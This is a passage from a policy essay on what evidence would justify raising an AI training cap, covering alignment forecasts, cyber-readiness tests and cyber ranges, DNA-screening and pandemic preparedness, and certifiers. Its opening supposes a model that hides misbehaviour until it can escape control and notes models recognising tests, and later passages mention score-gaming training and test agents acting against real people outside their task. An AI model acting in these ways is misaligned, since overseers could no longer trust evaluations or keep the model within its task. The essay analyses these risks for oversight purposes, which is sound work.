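A model might also hide dangerous behaviour until it is capable enough to succeed. If it aimed to escape human control and could predict that an early attempt would fail, it would have reason to behave well until then, and examiners would find no smaller version of the failure beforehand. Current models do misbehave in tests, often clumsily, which suggests that they do not yet hide misbehaviour consistently. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so this is less reassuring than it was in 2025.

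A long run of successful steps provides limited statistical support for the next one, because each step counts as one observation, however many trials it includes. If ten increases in a row go well, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one fails is 26%, by the same reasoning as before. Ten threefold increases would already have raised the cap 59,000-fold. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 successful steps. Confidence in the next model therefore has to come mostly from understanding why the earlier ones were safe.

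A test at the end of a training run comes too late if the model can do damage while it is still in training. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in October 2026 that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the new practices it considers most urgent. Westover compares waiting for a danger threshold to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. One remedy is to build a margin into the tests. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a 2023 commentary, argues that thresholds should assume that other people will get more out of a model than its testers could. For a training cap, examiners could require a model to pass by enough that a moderately worse successor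 would still be safe, and could test during each run as well as after it.

Regulators could also check whether developers can predict the next model's behaviour. Before a developer trains a model at 10^26 FLOP, its researchers would write down the failure rates they expect, based on models trained at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Outside evaluators would keep the predictions and compare them with the results. If the forecasts were accurate several times running, a forecast for 3 × 10^26 FLOP would deserve some trust. If they were badly wrong, the cap should stay where it was, even if the model passed the other tests.

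The tests would have to be ones the developer had never seen. Anthropic reports that Claude, working on its own, found training methods that improved models' scores on public benchmarks for all ten categories of alignment failure it tried, without making the models less capable. These methods may have improved the underlying behaviour, which would be encouraging. But if they improved only the scores, a developer could pass any published test without being ready for the next model. Accurate forecasts of a model's results on unseen tests would be harder to fake, though a model that hid its misalignment until it could act on it would satisfy those forecasts too.

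## Testing whether computer systems are hardened enough

Before raising a training cap, a regulator would want to know whether the computers at hospitals, water companies, banks and offices could withstand attackers using the models that the higher cap allows. Hardening these computers means making them harder to break into, mostly by fixing software flaws and closing off access that nobody needs. A test of cyber readiness has to cover all these kinds of organizations, whereas alignment tests examine a few models at a few companies.

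### Effort is easier to count than safety

A government could quickly find out how much organisations spend on security, how many specialists they employ, or how much of their code is in memory-safe languages, but none of these figures would show that systems are hardened enough. A hospital can double its security budget and still leave its most important server unprotected. Memory-safe languages rule out a common kind of programming error but leave many other flaws in place. Of the 95 publicly numbered flaws that Anthropic (2026) listed in early November from its own searches, 27 were of other kinds, such as faulty login checks. These 27 included four of the ten flaws rated critical.

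These measures are useful for deciding where to spend money, but a readiness test should measure results: how fast owners fix known flaws, how many they leave open, and how often the strongest available model can break in.

### The race to fix known flaws

When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can learn about the flaw it fixes. If they need five days to build a working attack and a hospital needs 30 to install the patch, the hospital is exposed for 25 days. AI directly shortens the attackers' time, but the hospital's time depends on staff, testing, and finding an hour when a machine can be switched off. Anthropic researchers wrote in June 2026 that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that only some owners have patched.

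A 2026 Linux flaw shows how long a fix can take to reach users. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, released a four-line fix in mid-October. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the fixes for Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still unfinished on 31 October. Their users could switch off the affected feature but had no finished patch to install for about two weeks. A researcher found about 2.1 million servers that outsiders could reach through the feature, and had already seen what looked like attackers searching for them. No large wave of attacks had followed by early November.

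Regulators could also count how many flaws stay open more than 30 days after attackers are known to have used them. The US cyber agency CISA publishes a list of such flaws, so every country could use the same one. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the listed flaws it tracked in internet-facing equipment such as firewalls. The median fix took 32 days, so more than half of the flaws were still open after a month.

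Inspectors would have to check from outside whether machines are patched, because some owners forget about machines and wrongly believe they have patched them. Neither measure covers flaws that only an attacker knows about.

### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose a million machines on the internet share a flaw, and their owners patch 95% of them within 30 days. That would be far better than Verizon's figures, but 50,000 machines would still be open, and an automated attacker could try them all. If 2% of the attempts succeeded, the attacker would get into 1,000 machines. Human criminals have to choose their targets, which protects many careless owners, but that protection shrinks as attacks take less effort.

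The average also doesn't show which machines are open. If 10,000 of the million belong to hospitals and utilities, all of them could be among the 50,000. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it almost certain that some systems will keep pace with AI-enabled threats while a large proportion become more vulnerable.

An organisation with many machines needs far more than 95% of them to be up to date. If a hospital has 60 exposed machines and each has an independent 95% chance of being up to date, the chance that all of them are is 0.95^60, or about 5%. For a 95% chance that all 60 are up to date, each machine would need about a 99.9% chance.

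It would make more sense to set a standard for the services people cannot do without, where the damage goes well beyond lost data. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions that the British department that pays pensions and benefits had some online services down for days after an AI-powered hack. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells cyber security services, wants critical infrastructure put on a "binding readiness clock" (*The Offensive Frontier*, 2026).

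Most of the readiness test's content would come from the NCSC's advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to deal with flaws in connected systems within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them effectively. It also wants them to be able to isolate and restore a compromised system while their critical services keep running. The test could turn this advice into two requirements for hospitals, power companies and water companies. They would have to close a known exploited flaw within 48 hours or disconnect the machine, and show in a drill that they could work without their main network for two weeks.

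Inspectors could test a sample of hospitals instead of visiting all of them. As with trials of a model, if 300 randomly chosen hospitals all passed unannounced tests, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all hospitals would fail. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so as many as 60 could still fail, and regulators would also want to know whether neighbouring hospitals could take their patients.

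If hospitals were allowed to disconnect old machines, the slowest hospitals would be less likely to delay the end of the cap, because a hospital can disconnect a scanner from the internet in a day even if replacing it would take years.

### What defenders did with a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, is the best available evidence on how much defenders can do with the kind of adaptation buffer Toner describes.

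Within a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws in their own software that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations, in sectors including power, water and healthcare.

Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Repairs there were much slower. The May figures below for reports and patches come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

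| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Each day over those five months, maintainers finished roughly three patches and received about 21 new reports. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic stopped searching.

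Anthropic reported in May that high or critical flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average covers only flaws that had been patched, and by then maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. A readiness test should therefore track every flaw from the day it is reported and measure the share still unpatched after 30 or 90 days.

The speed of patching depends mainly on people, who have to confirm that each flaw is real, write a report, design a repair and check that the repair breaks nothing. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies that fix their own code don't have to wait for anyone else, and they used a less capable Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

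The backlog probably looks worse than it is, because many of the reports don't call for a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity examines 34 published reports about curl, a widely used tool for moving data. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Claude also overrates severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

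The number of repairs is uncertain too. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the 629 fixes on its dashboard. The ledger is probably incomplete, because Garrity's own search found 442 numbered flaws credited to Anthropic. He knew of attackers using only two of those 442. The dashboard figure counts patches that maintainers have released, and Anthropic warns that owners may not have installed them.

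A regulator should not treat the number of flaws found as a measure of readiness, because that number rises when software is bad but also when the AI model searching for flaws improves or reports the same flaw twice.

### Attacking a test network

A more direct test is to have a model attack a cyber range, which is a copy of a company's network. The best known of the several AISI has built, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. In May, a newer version of the same model finished it twice as often and also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

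The Last Ones range is weakly defended on purpose. AISI spent five months on a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the exact counts.

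| Model | Test network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

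With ten runs each, the rise from three successes to six could be chance. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors could not.

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and NCSC reviewers found no complete route through its design, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A readiness test that relied on that review would have wrongly passed the system.

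The result is weaker evidence about real companies than the headlines suggested. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection but no security staff, some Windows protections were off, and the patches dated from before September. A setup error also let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without passwords. But a real company has more machines, more forgotten software and more people who make mistakes, all of which can help an attacker. The NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be safer than many live networks. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, doesn't regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but he thinks the newest models can perhaps already breach some British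 organisations.

"Hardened" also needs a definition. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Three months later, AISI reported that the same model had beaten a hardened range every time. Both findings can be right if the targets differed. A law that required systems to be "hardened" without defining the term would let companies choose whichever meaning was easier to meet.

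Cyber ranges mainly measure the attacker. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory outside testing of new models, which would also mainly measure the attacker. To measure defences, testers have to attack real organisations that have agreed to it, with their staff on duty. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo realistic attacks on their live systems, usually at least every three years. AI agents make such exercises riskier. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests this summer after agents acted against real people outside their task. Until testers can reliably keep an agent on its target, human specialists will probably have to approve each step, which makes the test safer but also slower than a real attack.

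### A pass against which attacker?

Only eight months separated the first success on The Last Ones from the result on Zero Energy. A certificate that a network is secure therefore means little unless it specifies the attacking model and its tools, starting access, budget, and number of attempts.

Tests need many runs because attackers can afford many attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. If a better-defended network stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, a test of ten runs would have a 90% chance of finding no break-in, but an attacker who kept trying at the same price would expect to get in for about $17,000. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failed runs in a row, which would cost about $50,000, an amount a power company can afford. In a live network, a hundred failed attempts should also alert the security staff, which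 is one reason to include those staff in the test.

How long a passing result might stay valid depends on which model is used in the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, got as far through The Last Ones as a Claude model released less than seven months earlier. Haigh expects downloadable models to reach abilities like those of the Astra models during 2027. A hospital that withstood GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026 would therefore have some months before most criminals had anything as strong, but it would have no such margin against a stolen or escaped model.

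Cyber tests have one advantage over alignment tests, which is that the new model can serve as the attacker in a closed laboratory before anyone outside has it. A regulator could raise the cap one step, give the resulting models to testers and critical services for six months, and allow the next step only if those services then withstood attacks by the models. A passing result would be valid only until a stronger model appeared. A training cap would make stronger models appear less often but wouldn't prevent them, because algorithms improve under a cap, and Mythos Preview became more capable between two versions of the same model.

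### Whether defenders could run out of flaws to fix

The cap could eventually end even if each new model finds new flaws, because a program has a finite number of lines and so a finite number of flaws. Each flaw that defenders repair is gone for attackers too, and defenders can search first because they have the source code and can get early access to the best models. On this view, the many flaws found in 2026 are a backlog from decades of careless programming, and the backlog will shrink. IBM and Red Hat have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used software and adapted the repairs to the older versions that companies still run, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), though the two companies did not say how severe the flaws were.

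Firefox is evidence for both sides. Those 271 flaws were more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Claude Opus 4.6, two versions earlier, so a browser that seemed nearly free of flaws when tested with one model still had many that a later model could find. But Mozilla repaired all 271, and nobody can use them against an updated copy of Firefox.

Regulators could estimate how many flaws remain in a program by having two teams search it independently. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws and the other finds 150, with 120 found by both. The second team found 60% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 60% of all the flaws. That puts the total at 150 / 0.6 = 250. Together the teams have found 230, leaving about 20. If they had only 30 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 1,000, with 680 still to find. The method tends to underestimate the total because both teams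 miss the hardest flaws, especially if they use similar models.

Some important programs still look far from hardened. Hackaday reports that in October, OpenAI spent ten days searching the core of Linux with an unreleased model and confirmed about 1,700 flaws. Other contributors patched more than a hundred flaws during the same ten days. Programmers also keep adding code, and faster with AI, so the number of flaws will fall only if they fix flaws faster than they introduce new ones.

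The argument works best for software that millions of people share, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. It works less well for networks, which each organisation sets up for itself. The error that gave the Astra models their head start was in a router that AISI's staff had configured, and their review missed it. Repairing every flaw in Linux would not have fixed that error, nor would it protect a hospital that never installs updates.

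The finite-flaws view makes a prediction that a regulator could use: each new model should find fewer serious flaws in the same well-maintained programs than the one before, even though it searches better. If the next generation found 30 in Firefox, that would be good evidence that defenders were catching up. If it found 3,000, Firefox would have been much further from ready than anyone thought, and the hospital systems, which get far less attention, probably would have been too.

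## Testing whether biodefence is ready

Biodefence is ready if society can contain an outbreak engineered with AI's help. The first defence is for DNA suppliers to refuse to make the pathogen's genetic material. If that fails, health agencies have to detect the disease, protective equipment and clean air have to slow its spread, and vaccines have to end the outbreak. Nobody can test these defences by releasing a dangerous virus, so the tests have to use harmless stand-ins, simulations and records of past outbreaks.

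### Refusing to make dangerous DNA

Biologists order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A careful supplier screens each order by comparing it with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The two obvious measures of readiness are the share of orders that suppliers screen and the share of dangerous test orders that they refuse.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), whose authors work at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic test orders. Current rates are far lower. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. It also describes a test in which a fictitious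 organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments that could together rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 in the industry's own screening consortium. Other researchers disputed the method, but the IFP essay mentions unpublished tests that support the general finding. Its authors helped to run one of those tests.

The first measure depends heavily on what regulators count. An older estimate puts the consortium's share of world DNA production at about 80%, so coverage by volume could look close to the target even though nearly every member tested had shipped the fragments. The results of test orders therefore deserve more weight than coverage by volume.

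Even if both targets were met, many dangerous orders would get through. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and each of them catches 90% of the dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 28% chance of getting the DNA on each attempt, and can try again after a refusal. If half of all refusals end with the attacker giving up or being arrested, the chance of eventual success is 0.28 / (1 − 0.72 × 0.5), or 44%. If 90% of refusals end that way, the chance is 30%. Much of the value of screening therefore depends on whether suppliers report suspicious orders and the police follow them up.

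The IFP paper says attackers should not be able to tell which suppliers screen, which is one reason the other test results remain unpublished. Keeping them unpublished is sensible for security, but a government that had to lift a cap based on those results would have to take them on trust.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains the stricter US rules that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Once the rules take full effect in October 2027, scientists with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will send test orders to check the screening rather than accept the suppliers' word. Privately funded buyers are exempt.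 Buyers will need to know which suppliers are certified, and that information could help an attacker find uncertified ones.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further gaps in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy exempts DNA-printing machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter pathogens without synthesising DNA. Parts of the policy will also be hard to measure. EBRC (2025), an American consortium of engineering biologists, advised the government that outside assessors should start with sequence screening, because the standards for measuring everything else, such as customer checks, still need work.

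### What a vaccine in 100 days would leave undone

The best-known target in biodefence is the 100 Days Mission, an international plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. If cases doubled every four days and nothing slowed the spread, one case would become about 33.6 million after 100 days, or 25 doublings. Starting from 1,000 cases, the same growth would in theory exceed the world's population by day 92.

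The 100-day count also starts late. It begins when a global health emergency is declared, according to CEPI's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security*. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared one for Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, a month after China reported the first cluster. If cases double every four days, they multiply by about 180 in a month.

The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine was authorised about 307 days after that declaration. Vaccine makers could probably go faster now for a virus closely related to one they have studied. But the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Most candidate products are stuck in phase 1, the first stage of human trials, according to the secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0*. Readiness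 can also fall. In 2025 the United States closed its antiviral drug discovery centres and a large vaccine programme. The secretariat itself is due to close in March 2027, so another body would have to take over its scorecard before a treaty could rely on it.

An authorised vaccine cannot protect most people until factories have made enough doses. Manufacturers produced roughly 11 billion Covid-19 doses in 2021, or 30 million a day. At that rate, giving two doses to 70% of the world's population would take about a year, so a vaccine authorised on day 100 would reach that share around day 470. Poorer countries would probably wait longest, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines. A readiness test should therefore set one date for the first vaccine and another for enough doses. Even if both dates are met, vaccines cannot be relied on to stop the first wave.

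### Noticing an outbreak early

Doctors will quickly notice a virus that fills hospitals with pneumonia patients, but they may miss one that spreads silently for weeks. Metagenomic sequencing can find such a virus because it reads all the genetic material in a sample, so nobody has to know in advance what to look for. The natural measure of how well it works is the share of a population infected before the virus is detected.

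Wastewater is the usual sample because one bottle can represent a whole city, but only a tiny fraction of its genetic material comes from any one human virus. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues worked out this fraction for 11 viruses by comparing wastewater data with infection rates. McLaren (2026), in *New preprint*, describes work on wastewater from aircraft, which carry the travellers most likely to spread a new disease. He warns that detection can depend less on whom researchers sample than on how much other microbes obscure the virus.

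Testing pooled swabs from passers-by may work better than testing wastewater. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* models a virus like the one that causes Covid-19, when 1% of people are catching it each week, and finds that pooled swabs would be 10 to 100 times as sensitive as wastewater. If that meant detecting the virus when a tenth to a hundredth as many people had it, and cases doubled every four days, the alarm would come 13 to 27 days earlier.

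These figures come from models, so no country yet has a proven detection level for a new virus. Regulators could measure one by adding a harmless artificial sequence to some samples without telling the laboratory, then recording how much of it was needed to raise the alarm and how long that took. Time matters as much as sensitivity, since the number of infections quadruples if the samples wait eight days for analysis.

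### Slowing the spread before the vaccine arrives

Protective equipment should be the easiest part of biodefence to measure, because inspectors can count respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out small particles. In March 2020, US officials said that the national stockpile held about 1% of what the country would need for a year of a severe pandemic. Governments rarely publish what they hold now, and a country that wanted others to accept that it was ready would have to let them inspect its stockpile.

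A useful measure is the share of essential workers who could be wearing a fitted respirator within a week. These workers keep hospitals, power, water and food supplies going. A country with 30 million of them would need 3 billion disposable respirators for 100 days, at one per worker per day. Buying 30 million reusable respirators with spare filters instead would make the target much easier to reach. Someone would still have to distribute them, check the fit and persuade people to wear them, and a warehouse inventory doesn't show whether that could be done within a week.

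Indoor air takes longer to improve. Ventilation and filters can remove airborne viruses, and ultraviolet light can disinfect the air. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of ventilation engineers, published a standard for buildings during an outbreak, which specifies about 20 litres of clean air per second for each person in a classroom. The standard is voluntary, and no government appears to publish the share of buildings that could meet it. Inspectors could test a sample of buildings by releasing harmless particles and timing how long the air takes to clear.

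Results from single rooms would overstate how much upgrading buildings reduces total transmission. Suppose upgraded buildings remove 75% of the virus that people would otherwise inhale from shared air. If half of all infections happen through shared air, and half of those happen in upgraded buildings, total transmission falls by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 19%. Most of the remaining transmission happens at home, at close range or in other buildings that nobody upgraded.

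A simple calculation shows how much the two links matter together. Suppose cases double every four days and each person infects others five days after catching the disease. Each case then causes about 2.4 more, so transmission must fall by 58% to stop growth. Two measures that cut it by 30% and 40% would together be just enough, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The table gives the share of the population infected 100 days after detection if the cuts begin on day 15 and no vaccine is available by then.

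| Cut in transmission from day 15 | Infected by day 100 if detected at 0.1% infected | Infected by day 100 if detected at 1% infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| 46% | 38% | 51% |
| 58% | 10% | 34% |
| 70% | 3% | 22% |

In this calculation, early detection doesn't help if nobody acts on it, and even the strongest measures leave a fifth of the population infected if detection comes late. The percentages are illustrative, because the calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet and ignores the precautions frightened people would take on their own. But a regulator could use this kind of model to combine separate test results into one standard, such as fewer than 5% of people catching the disease before day 100. That standard would let very clean air make up for slower detection, while a joint test would require every part of the defence to pass.

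### What happened to the best-known readiness score

Governments had a single score for pandemic readiness before Covid-19. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease. The United States came first and Britain second. More than 1.1 million Americans then died of Covid-19, and the US death rate was higher than in most other rich countries.

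Early studies suggested that this was not an isolated case. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) compared countries' scores on the index, and on a similar WHO-organised assessment by visiting experts, with deaths up to July 2020. Both scores correlated poorly with how countries fared. Some analyses found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

Better-prepared countries reported higher Covid-19 death rates partly because they counted deaths more completely. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, and the one with the better health system records 90% of the deaths while the other records 30%, the first country's death rate appears three times as high. Rich countries also have older populations, and Covid-19 mainly killed old people. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues,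 2022) concluded that this pattern was largely an artefact of misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

The link between index scores and deaths also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger EU countries and Britain, higher scores were associated with more deaths early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52), neither more nor fewer by the end of 2020, and fewer by July 2021 (−0.55).

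The most careful correction gives the index modest support. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) compared countries 300 days after their first case and found no clear link between the score and officially reported deaths. After the researchers adjusted for unrecorded deaths and for age, a 10% higher score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though the plausible range was from no reduction to almost 20%. The link was stronger for the part of the WHO assessment that covers detection.

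The index captured some of the differences between countries, but too little to decide when to lift a control. Its correlation of −0.55 accounts for about 30% of those differences, and the other 70% includes whatever went wrong in the United States. A score built mostly from published plans, laws and facilities cannot show whether leaders will use them or whether the public will cooperate.

Exercises come closer than rankings to showing whether a country is ready. From January to August 2019 the US government ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China. In a draft report that October, officials described too little money, shortages of protective equipment and confusion over which agency was in charge. The Global Health Security Index ranked the country first that same month. Within six months, all three problems had recurred in the response to Covid-19.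 Exercise Cygnus had given Britain a similar warning in 2016.

Both exercises consisted mostly of people in offices making decisions about an imaginary disease, and the preparedness secretariat still describes the systems for rapid activation as "under-tested". A readiness test could require a live exercise, with unannounced DNA orders, sequences hidden in wastewater samples, hospitals given 48 hours to fit their staff with respirators, and a vaccine maker told only on the morning it starts work which harmless virus to produce a trial batch against. Covid-19 showed that an exercise changes little if nobody acts on its findings, so to pass, a country would have to fix what went wrong and run the exercise again.

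### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

These measures all concern defence. For attackers, the best direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biological questions.

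The participants used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Without being taught how, they had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones, and do the work themselves. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

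Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded against 55% of the group without AI. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

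The trial's result is only mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have needed around 300 people in each group to detect a doubled success rate reliably.

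There are good reasons to think the danger could be lower or higher than the result implies. A real attacker would face a harder job, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join the steps into one project. But a real attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, five people succeeded without AI, and newer models make fewer mistakes. The IFP authors, whose employer helped to pay for the trial, think it will more likely than not be the last of its kind to find no substantial effect. Supporters of compulsory DNA screening call the present evidence "genuinely mixed" in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, though they think the trend is hard to dispute.

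No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. Without one, regulators would have to rely on written tests, which are weak evidence about laboratory work, or on AI companies' ratings of their own models, a form of self-certification.

### Measuring the defence, the threat or the gap

A test of the defence alone is the easiest to run, but its standard can go out of date. A target of catching 90% of dangerous DNA orders may be adequate until a model can rewrite a dangerous protein so that screening software misses it. AI design tools from about 2023 could already do this. Software makers have since updated their products, and when researchers made a few harmless proteins rewritten in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep working. But Zakaria and colleagues report that screening software still has difficulty detecting a redesigned sequence when somebody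 splits it into fragments.

If the test measured only the threat, the cap would stay until trials showed that AI gives novices little help. Such trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time the companies had released newer models. A cap would slow the release of new models, but some future model will probably help novices a great deal, and the cap would then stay in place however good the defences had become.

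The gap between the two is what matters, and estimating it means combining two uncertain numbers. For DNA screening, testers could measure the gap directly, as in the cyber tests, by using the strongest available model as the attacker. The model would plan orders that evade screening, using harmless sequences in place of dangerous ones.

Respirators and clean air work against an airborne virus whoever made it and however it was designed. A test of them therefore doesn't have to estimate how much AI helps the attacker, though it must assume how fast a disease might spread. Regulators could assume much faster spread than in the worst natural outbreaks, for example with cases doubling every two days instead of four. Each case would then cause about 5.7 more, and stopping growth would require cutting transmission by 82% instead of 58%. A country that could make that cut within two weeks of detection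 would depend much less on knowing what a novice could learn from the next model.

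## Who would certify readiness, and what follows if they are wrong

Before a cap can be raised, someone has to decide whether the results of the hospital drills, or the three million clean trials, amount to a pass. A *certifier* is the person or body whose finding allows the cap to be raised, either legally or in practice. The certifier could be the developers, licensed auditors, a national agency, an elected government or an international body.

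### Developers as their own certifiers

Developers know their models best, and for now they mostly certify themselves. This can work, as it did when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. But a company that certifies itself also interprets its own rules, and it loses money whenever it finds that it isn't ready.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that in the coming weeks the company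 would publish its own view of where it stood. Under a company's own policy, only the company's finding has any effect, even if an outside group such as METR gives an opinion.

US aviation uses a halfway arrangement, in which the regulator lets aircraft makers' engineers do much of its certification work, partly because it lacks enough experts of its own. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The regulator had full legal authority throughout, but Boeing misled it by withholding information about flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes, in which 346 people died.

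Developers would also struggle to certify readiness together. If they jointly decided that nobody was ready to train larger models, a US court could treat the decision as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that safety reasons are unlikely to be a successful defense if it does, so the companies would probably need government involvement or a change in the law.

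### Outside evaluators

The most developed arrangement for outside evaluators began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

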